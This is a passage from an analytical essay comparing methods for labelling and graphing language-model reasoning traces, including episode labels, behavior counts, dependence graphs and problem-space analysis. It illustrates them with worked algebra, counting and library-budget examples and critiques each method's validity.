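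Agreement was lower in the SAT study. GPT-4.1 matched the human label for 59.5% of sentences with a basic prompt and 68.1% with a prompt that included the code book and some examples. On a test set of 30% of the data, the second prompt reached 80.5%, with a kappa of 0.76. The gap between 68.1% and 80.5% is large for samples from the same 38 responses, so the result seems to depend heavily on which sentences are tested.

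All of these figures compare a language model with people. They don't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label, and that rate limits the accuracy we can expect. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their annotators until they agreed sufficiently, but careful readers would still disagree about sentences like the third one above.

### What the labels show across models

Episode labels do not require a prior description of the problem space. The same eight labels apply to a geometry proof or a counting argument, written by any model, so researchers can compare models on problems whose states nobody could write down. The table gives some of ThinkARM's results, as shares of the tokens each model wrote on Omni-MATH.

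| Model | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8% | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 9,250 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.9% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% | 9,897 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6% | 36.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0% | 65.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 tokens |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 40.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 690 tokens |

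The two Qwen3-32B rows come from the same model in two modes, so its size can't explain the difference. The model wrote about 1,500 tokens of tentative suggestions per problem with reasoning on, compared with 26 with reasoning off. For OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, researchers could see only the final responses, and less than 1% of that text was exploration.

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It has less than a four-hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's parameters and is much weaker at mathematics, but its traces have a similar mix of labels. A model can evidently learn how often to explore and verify without learning to do either well.

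The labels also tend to come in a regular order. Li, Fan and colleagues divided each trace into 25 equal parts and counted the labels in each. Reading falls off sharply after the start, while analysis, planning and exploration decline more slowly. Implementation peaks in the middle, and verification increases toward the end. Monitoring is most common near the beginning and the end. These are averages over many traces, so a single trace could still alternate between exploring and checking throughout.

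The researchers looked for such alternation by finding short label sequences that distinguish reasoning traces from other text. The best indicators were exploration followed by monitoring, monitoring followed by exploration, and verification followed by exploration. They take this as evidence that reasoning models go through loops where ordinary models proceed straight to the answer. But the measure records only whether a sequence occurs at least once. A trace of 10,000 tokens has many more places where a given sequence could occur than a response of 700, so length alone could produce part of this result.

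### Correct and incorrect traces

ThinkARM also examined which labels go with correct answers, by fitting a logistic regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models. The regression predicts the probability of a correct answer from a weighted sum of features, including each label's share of the text, the number of times each label followed each of the others, and the length of the trace. The fitting method sets the weights of less useful features to zero.

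The share of exploration had the largest negative weight, −0.54. Transitions from exploration directly to verification (−0.45) or to an answer (−0.41) also had negative weights. Transitions from exploration to monitoring (+0.41) or analysis (+0.31) had positive weights, as did the share of verification (+0.21). Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that successful traces resolve the uncertainty of exploration through monitoring or renewed analysis, while unsuccessful ones continue without it or end too early.

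This account resembles Schoenfeld's, but other explanations also fit the data. Hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more wrong answers, and the regression doesn't adjust for difficulty. It also selects from about 75 features, many of them closely related, using only 500 traces, and the researchers report no test on new traces. The weight on exploration followed by monitoring means that, other things equal, correct traces more often have a remark like "Hmm" after a "maybe". The model may have reconsidered its suggestion at that point, but one would have to read the next few sentences to know.

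Labels are more convincing when they show how a change in training affected a model's writing. Li, Fan and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three versions that other researchers had trained to write less. One version, L1, cut the average length from 9,897 tokens to 2,437, and the share of verification fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. A version by Arora and Zanette cut the length to 5,312 tokens and kept verification at 9.9%. Measuring only accuracy and length would not have shown that L1 cut verification proportionally more than other text.

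The share of tokens under each label also depends on the problem. On 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode used 55.9% of its tokens for verification, about five times its share on olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 used 8.2%. Qwen3-32B's heavy checking on easy problems is more likely to be a habit than a response to uncertainty.

### Counting behaviors

Another approach counts a few behaviors per trace and leaves the rest of the text unlabelled. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) uses four behaviors that are close to parts of classical search. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) adopts the same prompt and tests its reliability. The two right-hand columns show how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro's counts agree with those of a person or GPT-5.2, where 1 means identical counts.

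| Behavior | What counts | With a person | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The model compares a result with the target | .981 | .995 |
| Backtracking | It sees that a path won't work and explicitly goes back to try another approach | .921 | .829 |
| Subgoal setting | It breaks the problem into intermediate goals | .559 | .810 |
| Backward chaining | It starts from the target and works back to what is given | .578 | .756 |

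Verification in this sense is a goal test. Means-ends analysis uses subgoals and backward chaining, and the program and the person agreed least on these two. The two language models agreed with each other much more than Gemini agreed with the person, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for a check by people.

The high figure for backtracking also has limits. Of the 80 traces in the test, 50 came from a small model being trained on Countdown, where a failed attempt typically ends with a number that plainly differs from the target. Failed attempts are less obvious in mathematical prose. The test also compared only totals, so two coders who each counted three returns in a trace would agree perfectly even if they had counted different passages.

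Gandhi and colleagues used the counts to explain why reinforcement learning on Countdown improved one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, far more than another, Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen already showed the behaviors before training, and Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples that contained the behaviors, reinforcement learning then improved it about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones if they showed the behaviors. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the behaviors and observed the effect. But the examples showed complete lines of reasoning, so Llama may also have learned things from them that the four counts don't measure.

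Kim and colleagues add four behaviors that they associate with conversation, including shifts of perspective and conflicts between perspectives. They argue that reasoning models simulate a debate among several speakers. On 8,262 problems, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B showed most of these behaviors more often than the corresponding ordinary models, even after an adjustment for length. The prompt used by Kim and colleagues gives "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of conflict between perspectives. The same words would probably count as verification under ThinkARM's code book, and could be the start of a return for Gandhi and colleagues. Because the words fit all three descriptions, a high count is weak evidence for the theory behind the label.

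More of a behavior isn't always better either. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with rewards only for accuracy and format, shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160 of 250, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

### The same labels for people and models

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer list of 28 elements drawn from cognitive science research. The list includes verification, backtracking and backward chaining, along with broader qualities such as logical coherence. GPT-4.1 marks the passages that show each element, then scores the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2) in the trace as a whole. The revised version of the study covers 192,212 model traces.

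It also includes 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems, and 450 traces by 15 models on the same problems. Only ten of the problems are story problems like those in mathematics classes. The others are questions such as why a friend takes so long to answer messages. The table gives average scores for three elements, adjusted for trace length.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
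|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

Models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements. This may partly reflect the difference between speech and writing, since people leave familiar steps unsaid. Comparisons within each group are more informative. People's reasoning was much less coherent when they got a problem wrong, while models' reasoning was only slightly less coherent. Models also verified far less on open-ended cases than on story problems (a drop of 0.76, compared with 0.16 for people).

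Backtracking was more common in the models' correct traces on these 30 problems, but in the large collection it was associated with failure on problems that have a fixed procedure. Both results are plausible, because a model that goes back may be recovering from an error or struggling with a problem that is too hard for it. A score for the whole trace can't distinguish these cases. The definition of backtracking also includes correcting earlier reasoning, so a model that fixes a slip can receive the label without returning to an earlier state.

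The researchers had people score a set of pilot traces and revised GPT-4.1's instructions over several rounds until the results were satisfactory. The same people reviewed the output each time, so this is weaker evidence of reliability than a test on new traces. Agreement is probably harder to reach with 28 elements, several of which overlap, than with four.

They also turned the sequences of elements typical of correct traces into written advice and put it at the start of the prompt. This raised the strongest models' accuracy on open-ended problems by 9.7 percentage points. On problems with a fixed procedure, the average change across all 15 models was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Knowing which functions to perform, and in which order, seems to help little when the hard part is performing them correctly.

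### Which sentences change the answer

A label describes what a sentence appears to do, but the sentence may have no effect on the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure this effect in *Thought Anchors*. They stop a trace just before a sentence and have the model continue 100 times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means something different from the original. They consider the original sentence important if the final answers from these continuations differ substantially from those in runs that keep it.

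Suppose a model is solving the counting problem above and writes "Maybe small cases will show a pattern." In other runs it might write "Let me use remainders" at that point. If both kinds of run reach the answer 66 equally often, the suggestion to try small cases had little effect on the answer. If the runs without that suggestion often reach a different answer, the model's answer depended on it.

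Bogdan and colleagues found that a small share of sentences had an outsized influence, typically those that plan or backtrack. Calculations, which take up much of a trace, tended to matter less. Two other methods, which examine how later text draws on earlier sentences inside the model, also identified planning and backtracking sentences as influential. These results support labelling sentences by function, because the labels distinguish sentences that differ in their effect on the answer.

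A necessary sentence can still score low, because the method measures whether the answer would have changed without it. If the model leaves out a calculation, it will often do the same calculation a line later and reach the same answer. Plans score high partly because several reasonable plans are available at most points, whereas a correct calculation has only one result.

Kim and colleagues instead intervened inside a model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with words like "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model played Countdown. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model verified about six more times and backtracked about one more time per trace. But in their statistical analysis, the four counted behaviors accounted for only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy.

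### Functions without states

The following two made-up traces are about the equation x² + xy + y² = 12. Both receive the labels explore, implement, monitor, explore, implement.

- "Maybe try x = y. Then 3x² = 12. Wait. Maybe try x = −y instead. Then x² = 12."
- "Maybe try x = y. Then 3x² = 12. Wait. Maybe divide by 3. Then x² = 4."

The first model backtracks by returning to the original equation and making a different assumption. The second continues from the equation it has just derived. The label "explore" gives the function of the fourth sentence in each trace, but not the state the model explores from, the operator it applies or the state it returns to, if any. A third model that wrote "Maybe try x = y" again after the "wait" and repeated its calculation would receive the same five labels.

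A trace can therefore have many "explore" and "verify" labels and still fail most of the tests for a search. For example, the model might make a series of unconnected suggestions, remark that each seems doubtful, and never follow any of them up. Conversely, a model might work through three assumptions in order without writing "maybe" or "wait". Its trace would get mostly "implement" labels, although it contained a complete small search.

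The labels give some evidence about generation and evaluation, since a tentative suggestion often introduces a candidate and a verification sentence may contain a judgment. They give almost no evidence about states and operators, and only the model's next steps show whether a judgment affected selection. ThinkARM's label sequences record the order of functions in the text, but they don't record when a sentence continues an idea from fifty lines earlier. Newell and Simon's problem behavior graphs recorded such connections.

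Labels can still help an analyst decide where to look for new branches. In a trace of 400 sentences, a new branch is most likely to begin at one of the 30 or 40 that explore or plan. To check whether one does, the analyst has to identify the earlier sentence that each of them continues from, as methods that turn a trace into a graph do.

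## Mathematics problems: drawing a graph when nothing fixes the states

In the Game of 24, the remaining numbers determine the state, and a coder who is unsure of the state can redo the arithmetic. A mathematical trace has no equivalent, so the analyst has to choose what counts as a state, and different choices give different graphs of the same text. ReJump also draws trees of mathematical traces, but checking those trees on MATH-500 tested only how well a program applied one definition of a partial solution, not whether another definition would be better.

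### One trace, three graphs

The following made-up trace solves a short algebra problem.

1. "We know x + y = 5 and xy = 3, and we want x² + y²."
2. "From the sum, y = 5 − x."
3. "Put that into the product: x(5 − x) = 3."
4. "So x² − 5x + 3 = 0."
5. "The roots will have √13 in them, which is messy."
6. "Wait, square the sum instead: x² + 2xy + y² = 25."
7. "Since xy = 3, that is x² + 6 + y² = 25."
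8. "So x² + y² = 19."

One way to draw the graph is to group the lines of reasoning by the kind of step they contain and link each kind to the one that follows. Another is to link each line to the earlier lines whose content it uses. A third is to use the equations the model works from as nodes and draw a link wherever an algebraic operation turns one into the next.

```
KINDS OF STEP
state > rearrange > substitute > rearrange > comment
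      > expand > substitute > rearrange

DEPENDENCE
line 1 > lines 2, 3, 6 and 7
line 2 > line 3
line 3 > line 4
line 4 > line 5
line 6 > line 7
line 7 > line 8

OPERATORS
x + y = 5, xy = 3
  > y = 5 − x  > x(5 − x) = 3  > x² − 5x + 3 = 0
  > x² + 2xy + y² = 25  > x² + 6 + y² = 25  > x² + y² = 19
```

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Most links leaving one node | Cycles | Returns to an earlier node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
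| Kinds of step | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dependence | 8 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The graph of kinds has three returns to earlier nodes, at lines 4, 7 and 8, where the model rearranges or substitutes again. The model changes its approach at line 6, which the graph shows as a move to a new node rather than a return.

The dependence graph can't contain a cycle, because a line can only use what came before it. Four links lead out of line 1, to lines 2, 3, 6 and 7. Only lines 2 and 6 are alternative ways to begin, since lines 3 and 7 just use the fact that xy = 3.

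The operator graph shows one return, from the quadratic to the original equations. It has no node for line 5, where the model evaluates its first attempt and gives its reason for abandoning it.

So a link can mean that one thing came after another, depends on it, or was produced from it by an operator. Only the last is the relation in Newell's definition of a problem space. An operator's result normally depends on the state it came from, but a line can also depend on an earlier line that it wasn't produced from. For example, line 7 depends on line 1 for the value of xy, but the model reached line 7 by working on the equation in line 6.

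Even the operator graph depends on how the analyst defines a state. If a state is everything the trace has established so far, or all the text so far, each line adds to the previous state, and the graph is a single chain without a return. The equation x² − 5x + 3 = 0, for example, is still true after the model gives up on it. A mathematician who tries a valid but unhelpful manipulation has nothing to take back, unlike S3, whose return showed up in what he knew because he had to take back his supposition that O was 1 in the cryptarithmetic puzzle. To see backtracking here, the analyst has to define the state as the equation the model is currently working on.

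### Links that mean "this came next"

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, drew graphs of the first kind, but grouped the steps by the model's internal activations. They split each trace at its line breaks and averaged the activations over each line. They then sorted the lines from all the problems in a dataset into groups with similar averages, using 200 groups by default. Each group is a node, and a link joins the groups of two successive lines. In one model, one group consisted of multiplications, another of additions, and another of lines with "wait".

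DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, produced graphs with cycles more often than the ordinary model it came from. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 61% of the reasoning model's graphs contained a cycle, against 13% of the ordinary model's. The figures were 75% and 6% on MATH-500, and 93% and 33% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The number of groups made little difference to this gap. On GSM8K, the reasoning model's share fell from 63% with 50 groups to 56% with 200, while the ordinary model's stayed between 12% and 14%.

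A cycle means only that the model did the same kind of thing twice, with something else in between. Minegishi and colleagues connect these cycles with the moments when a model reconsiders its answer, but a direct solution that multiplies, adds and multiplies again also produces one.

Length also matters, as it did for ThinkARM's label sequences. If a model moved at random among 200 groups, changing groups at every step, about 17% of its 10-step traces and 98% of its 40-step traces would contain a cycle. The comparison doesn't adjust for length, so length could produce much of the difference.

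The results for models of different sizes also suggest that cycles are a poor measure of good reasoning. On AIME 2024, the shares of problems with a cycle correspond to 27, 28, 30 and 28 of the 30 problems for the four sizes. The second-largest model had a cycle on every problem but was less accurate than the largest. Minegishi and colleagues found that the second-largest model sometimes switched languages mid-trace, and suggest that this caused some of its cycles.

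They also measured each graph's diameter, the length of the shortest route between the two nodes that are furthest apart. Reasoning models' graphs had larger diameters, which the researchers interpret as broader exploration. But a derivation that goes through many different kinds of step without branching also has a large diameter, and revisiting a node often creates a shortcut that makes the diameter smaller.

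A third measure, the small-world index, is high when a node's neighbors tend to be linked to each other and routes across the graph are short, relative to a random graph. At the same layer, it averaged 0.24 for the reasoning model and 0.04 for the ordinary one on AIME 2024. Both values are below 1, the usual threshold for calling a graph small-world.

An analyst can also combine many runs of a model on the same problem into one graph. Each node is a group of sentences that mean the same thing, and two nodes are linked if one followed the other in at least one run. Each run is a path through the graph. Unlike a single trace, the graph shows what else the model might have written at a given point.

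A branch in such a graph doesn't imply that the model compared two options, though. If half the runs on the algebra problem substituted for y and the other half squared the sum, the combined graph would branch at the problem statement, even if no run mentioned more than one method. Grouping sentences by similarity is also risky. If each sentence only has to resemble one other in its group, the group can end up containing sentences with nothing in common. Requiring every sentence to resemble all the others in its group prevents this, but may leave the same idea in several groups.

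### Links that mean "this depends on that"

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, built dependence graphs with larger nodes. They split each trace at blank lines and had a language model merge neighboring pieces into steps in several ways. They kept the version that scored best on a formula that favored steps that were coherent, distinct from their neighbors and close to a target length. For every pair of steps, the language model judged whether the earlier one supported, contradicted or had no bearing on the later one. It repeated these judgments until the results were stable or it reached a limit.

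Three of their measures are:

- **exploration density**, the number of links divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of steps
- **branching ratio**, the share of steps with more than one outgoing link
- **convergence ratio**, the share of steps with more than one incoming link

They tested three reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with three kinds of prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the models less accurate and their graphs simpler. With no examples, Qwen3-32B answered 56.2% of the questions correctly, and its graphs had a branching ratio of 0.835. With long examples written by a model, it answered 50.1% correctly and the ratio fell to 0.283. Across the results, accuracy correlated with density (0.68), branching (0.67) and convergence (0.68).

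These correlations come from nine pairs of averages, one for each combination of model and prompt, so they don't show that a model's more branched traces are more likely to be correct. The examples changed the length of the traces as well as their structure, and the largest model was also the most accurate, so branching may not have caused the higher accuracy.

The name "branching ratio" is also misleading. A step gets more than one outgoing link whenever two later steps use it, as when a solver derives a formula and applies it twice. A proof that uses each lemma several times would have a high branching ratio even if the solver never considered an alternative.

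The measures also depend on how the analyst divides the text. Xiong and colleagues set the target length so that the number of steps is about the square root of the number of pieces, but always between 3 and 30. If each line of the algebra trace were a piece, the target would be three steps. A natural division is the problem (line 1), the first attempt (lines 2 to 5) and the second attempt (lines 6 to 8), with links from the problem to each attempt.

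| Division of the algebra trace | Density | Branching ratio | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps | 9/56 = 0.16 | 1/8 = 0.13 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Three steps | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0/3 = 0 |

Merging the lines doubles the density, more than doubles the branching ratio and removes all the convergence. A difference between two models can therefore come from how each one breaks its text into paragraphs. The target length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Xiong and colleagues don't report comparing their graphs with graphs drawn by people.

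*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller units. Each node is usually a sentence, but the paper splits a sentence if its parts have different functions. Line 6 of the algebra trace would become a plan ("square the sum instead") and a piece of reasoning (the equation). The model's text has eight types of node, including plans, facts, assumptions and reflections. Fourteen types of link connect the nodes. One type connects a premise to what follows from it, another a plan to the step that carries it out, and another a statement to a remark expressing doubt about it.

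The episode labels could identify a doubtful remark, but the links also show which statement it was about. In traces by three reasoning models on mathematics and science problems, another language model rated as correct 78.1% of the statements that the reasoning model commented on favorably, 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those it rejected. The remarks therefore carry information about correctness, although almost half of the rejections were wrong.

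They also traced which steps led to the final answer. Of all the errors in the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% had no chain of links to an answer, 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% led to an incorrect one. One would expect this if models often abandon a faulty line of reasoning. However, the program that drew these graphs missed or mislabelled many links, and a single missing link can disconnect an error from the answer, so the 79.6% figure may be too high.

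The reasoning models' graphs resembled each other closely. The researchers counted how often each type of link connected each pair of node types, then measured how much these frequencies differed between models, with 0 meaning identical. Two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 0.010. The two reasoning models therefore use similar kinds of transition, though they could still explore entirely different states.

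### What a backtracking link connects

Some graphs do have links for backtracking. In *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cut traces at words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", and call the pieces planning units. A language model then groups neighboring units into nodes, such as a reasoning step, an intermediate answer or a check, and connects them with links for reasoning, checking and backtracking. Cutting at these words is convenient, but if a trace changes direction without one, the change can fall in the middle of a unit.

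One of their examples asks for the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. The model first works out that each of the three arcs between the points must be shorter than half the circle. It later reaches an answer of 1/2 (the researchers had planted an error in the text), checks it, and tries another method. The backtracking link runs from the answer of 1/2 to the new attempt, so it records what the model gave up but not where it started again. The new attempt uses the condition about the arcs, but the graph has no link from the node containing that condition to the new attempt.

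In Lee and colleagues' scheme, a backtracking link connects a plan to an alternative plan. On a strict reading, the algebra trace has no such link, because the model never stated its first plan. When a trace states both plans, an analyst can find the point of return by following the premises of the first step after the new plan. Combining backtracking links with premises in this way produces something close to an operator graph, but the analyst must still decide which premise is the state and which are facts that the operator uses.

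*REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the scheme, illustrates another difficulty with a complete trace. The task is to prove that no number of the form 4n + 3 is a perfect square. The model lists the first few squares and states that they all leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. It proves this for even and odd numbers, then writes "Alternatively" and proves it again with remainders. Finally, it assumes that a square of the form 4n + 3 exists and derives a contradiction in both cases.

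The second proof returns to the original problem and continues differently, so it is backtracking in the classical sense. But the first proof had already succeeded, and the return serves as a check. A count of alternatives would not distinguish it from a return after a dead end.

The two cases in the final proof aren't alternatives either, because a proof by cases has to complete every branch, whereas a search for a solution needs only one branch to succeed. The 2026 study reports 2,514 patterns related to depth-first search, which it finds mostly by looking for one assumption that leads to another. Some of these may be proofs by cases, where the model never had to choose between branches.

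### Changing the representation

All of these methods put the whole trace into one graph. This causes trouble when the solver changes the problem space, as in Simon and Newell's puzzle about the number of matches in a tennis tournament with 109 players. Suppose a model starts by counting round by round. The first round has 54 matches and leaves 55 players, 54 winners and one who didn't play. The next round has 27 matches and leaves 28 players. The model then writes, "Wait, each match knocks out exactly one player, and 108 have to go, so there are 108 matches."

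In the first space, a state is the number of players left and the number of matches so far, and applying an operator means playing a round. Continuing round by round also works, since 54 + 27 + 14 + 7 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 108. But no sequence of rounds leads to the model's last remark, which belongs to a different description of the problem that uses neither the rounds nor the draw.

The new line doesn't fit in a graph whose states are rounds. The analyst could leave it out, which removes the step that solves the problem, or attach it to the problem statement as another branch, which makes it look like one more way of arranging the rounds. A scheme that labels the reasoning by function would record a new plan whether the model took a new path through the same space or moved to another space, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

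The model's next few lines can help show whether it has stayed in the same space or moved to a new one. If they still describe players and rounds, the model has probably stayed. If they use quantities that have no counterpart in the earlier states, the analyst should draw a second graph and mark where the model moved to it.

The algebra trace is less clear. The first attempt is to find x and y, while the second gives x² + y² without finding either number. The operator graph above places both attempts in a single space of equations, which makes line 6 a return. The eight lines also fit a reading with two spaces, one of unknown numbers and one of expressions. An analyst who reads them that way would draw two graphs and record a change of representation.

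### Tests for a choice of states

One test is whether different people draw the same graph. For the 2026 scheme, two of four annotators independently coded each of 31 traces. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for links. Both values are high, and the calculation included more than 120,000 pairs of nodes that could have been linked.

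However, one researcher had divided the traces into nodes beforehand, and all the annotators used that division. The result shows that people can agree on types and links when given the same nodes, but not whether they would choose the same nodes themselves, which is the harder question when nothing in the problem fixes the states.

The large-scale findings also depend on a program's coding. Lee and colleagues measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the program's choices that were right with the share of the right choices it found. The program scored 0.865 for node types but 0.646 for links. When the researchers instead corrected the program's graphs for 30 traces and counted the changes, the score for links was 0.869. People who start from a finished graph may accept links they wouldn't have drawn themselves, so the lower score is probably the better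 measure of the program's accuracy on links.

For *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draw reference graphs for 130 traces, and people reviewed them and discarded unclear examples. Five other models then drew graphs for the same traces. Among nodes that overlapped sufficiently with one in the reference, the models gave 75.0% the right type on average. Their graphs had an average similarity to the reference graphs of 69.7 out of 100, but a graph with the right shape and every label wrong would still score at least 50.

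Agreement between coders isn't enough to justify a choice of states. Two coders who cut every trace into ten equal parts would agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing from their nodes about how the model reasons.

Prediction is a more demanding test. If the states capture what matters, two texts that put the model in the same state should lead to similar next steps:

P(next step | text A) ≈ P(next step | text B)

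A researcher could test a grouping of texts into states by having a model continue many times from two texts in the same state. For example, "Since xy = 3, x² + 6 + y² = 25" and "The product is 3, so x² + y² + 6 = 25" should usually lead to the same equation. Two texts in different states should lead to different continuations more often. If all multiplications were grouped into one state, the researcher might be able to predict that an addition comes next, but not which numbers the model will add.

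With many runs on one problem, a researcher could also stop a new run partway, find the nodes it has passed through, and predict its final answer from earlier runs that passed through the same nodes. If these predictions were no more accurate than ones made by simply comparing the wording of the runs, the nodes would add nothing to the text they came from.

The third test is to alter a state and see what changes. In line 7 of the algebra trace, a researcher could replace the 6 with an 8 and let the model continue. If it writes x² + y² = 17, it has worked from the altered equation. If it still writes 19, it may have relied on the value of xy in line 1 or on something it had already computed. It might also correct the error, which would suggest that it compares the equation with the earlier lines. Rewording line 7 without changing the equation would show how much of the effect comes from the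 wording rather than the state.

Lee and colleagues ran a related test on traces by QwQ-32B. For each pair of nodes, they prevented the model from drawing on the earlier one and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in the later one. The links in their graphs matched the largest effects better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that linked each node to the ones just before it.

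This could mean that people see dependencies in the text that the model doesn't use, or that the measurement misses dependencies the model does use. When a model restates an equation or builds on it, later steps can get the information from that later text, so hiding the original may have little effect even if everything after it depends on the equation. Changing the equation throughout the trace would avoid this problem, because no correct copy would be left for the model to use.

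## Open-ended questions: reasoning without a goal test

People also ask models how to deal with a difficult colleague, how to lay out a garden, or whether a city should ban cars from its center, and no program can check the answers. In the Game of 24, by contrast, a few lines of code can test whether the goal has been reached, and even a loosely written proof is either valid or not. Advice can be better or worse, but nothing in the question determines when the model has finished.

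### The six questions applied to a piece of advice

The following made-up trace answers the question "Our town library has $20,000 to spend and wants more teenagers to visit. What should it do?"

1. "The library could stay open later, buy video games or hire a youth worker."
2. "A youth worker would use up $20,000 in a few months."
3. "Later hours cost less, and teenagers are in school for most of the day anyway."
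4. "But is it really the hours that keep them away?"
5. "Maybe the library should ask them first."
6. "Games would attract some, though they might not borrow any books."
7. "Does that matter? The library only wants them to visit."
8. "Going back to the hours, it could open until eight on two evenings and let a group of teenagers decide how to spend the rest."
9. "That seems like a balanced plan."

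Generation and evaluation are easy to find. The model names three options in line 1 and adds more in lines 5 and 8. It judges an option by its cost in line 2 and one by its likely effect in line 6. Selection is probable, because the model adopts the option it rated well in line 3 and drops the one it rated badly in line 2. To confirm this, a researcher would have to reverse those judgments and let the model continue.

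The states are less clear. After line 3, a reader can list three options and evaluations of two of them. A reader could take line 5 as adding a fourth option or as changing the question from what to buy to what teenagers want. Careful readers might disagree, and the states they identify would then differ for the rest of the trace.

Operators are the hardest part to identify. Line 2 compares a cost with the budget, line 4 questions an assumption, line 7 interprets the goal, and line 8 combines an old option with a new one. At this level of detail, nearly every line needs its own operator. General operators such as "add an option" and "judge an option" recur, but they would fit a discussion of any subject, and applying one doesn't determine the result. By contrast, when S3 processed a column in the cryptarithmetic puzzle, arithmetic determined what he should find.

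Line 8 is backtracking if the state is the option under discussion, but not if the state is everything the model has considered so far. Line 9 resembles a goal test, but the library didn't ask for balance, and many other plans would pass. A real test would be to count teenage visitors a year later.

### ThinkProbe

*ThinkProbe* (Kerkouri, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measures 4,200 traces of this kind, collected from seven reasoning models on 200 open-ended questions in ten domains, an average of three traces per model and question. It turns each trace into a graph with eight types of node and six types of link, and the graph can contain cycles.

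Many other methods have a language model read a trace and write out its graph. Kerkouri and colleagues instead use fixed rules to cut the text into segments, then a discriminative model to link the segments by meaning. A discriminative model picks from a given set of answers, such as "related" or "unrelated". It doesn't write any text, so it can't add a step that isn't in the trace, and the same trace should normally produce the same graph.

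*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls the division of a trace underdetermined, because neighboring sentences can be separate steps or fragments of one calculation. It reports that dividing traces by meaning gave unstable boundaries, so it uses fixed rules. Fixed rules make the boundaries reproducible, but someone has to choose the rules, and they may still cut in the wrong place. In the library trace, a rule that cuts after every question mark would separate "Does that matter?" from its answer.

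Kerkouri and colleagues calculate 19 measures from each graph, in five groups: breadth, depth, structure, metacognition and efficiency. In four of the groups, the measures varied more between models than between domains, with up to four times the variance. At fourfold, models typically lay about twice as far from the average as domains did. The exception was the structure group, which depended on the domain. They conclude that the structure of reasoning, in a broader sense than the group's name, is a stable property of a model.

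That finding doesn't settle whether the measures capture search or style, because both can be stable. A writer may always offer three options and a caveat, and breadth-first search proceeds level by level on every puzzle. Heuristic search, however, uses information from the problem, so a question with one sensible answer should produce a narrower graph than a question with five. Domain averages can't show this, because each domain may contain both kinds of question. A model could adapt to every question and still have the same average breadth in all ten domains.

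Style is a plausible explanation, because a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces wrote a similar mix of episodes but was much weaker at mathematics. One test would be to rewrite traces in another tone while keeping every option, judgment and return. If the breadth score changed, it would be measuring wording. A second test would be to add a fact to the question, such as that the library building has to close at six, and check whether the model spends less of its trace on later hours.

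Lee and colleagues found a different pattern in their graphs for *ReasoningFlow*. Besides mathematics and science problems, they used 24 debatable statements, such as that flag burning should be prohibited, and the model had to take a side and give reasons. The mix of links in the graphs varied mainly by task and differed little between reasoning models. Traces on the debatable statements often listed several sub-arguments in sequence, with one plan leading to the next, while mathematics traces contained more deduction.

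The two results may be compatible. Olympiad problems probably differ from debates much more than open-ended domains differ from each other, and ThinkProbe's "structure" group also varied by domain. But Lee and colleagues tested agreement between human coders only on mathematics, physics and chemistry, and people might agree less about the links in an argument.

Lee and colleagues judged steps on the debatable statements by matching the steps to arguments from a collection of 30,000 that people had scored for quality from 0 to 1. These scores are a reasonable substitute for evaluation, but they don't replace a goal test, because no score marks the point where an answer is complete.

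### Simon's account of ill-structured problems

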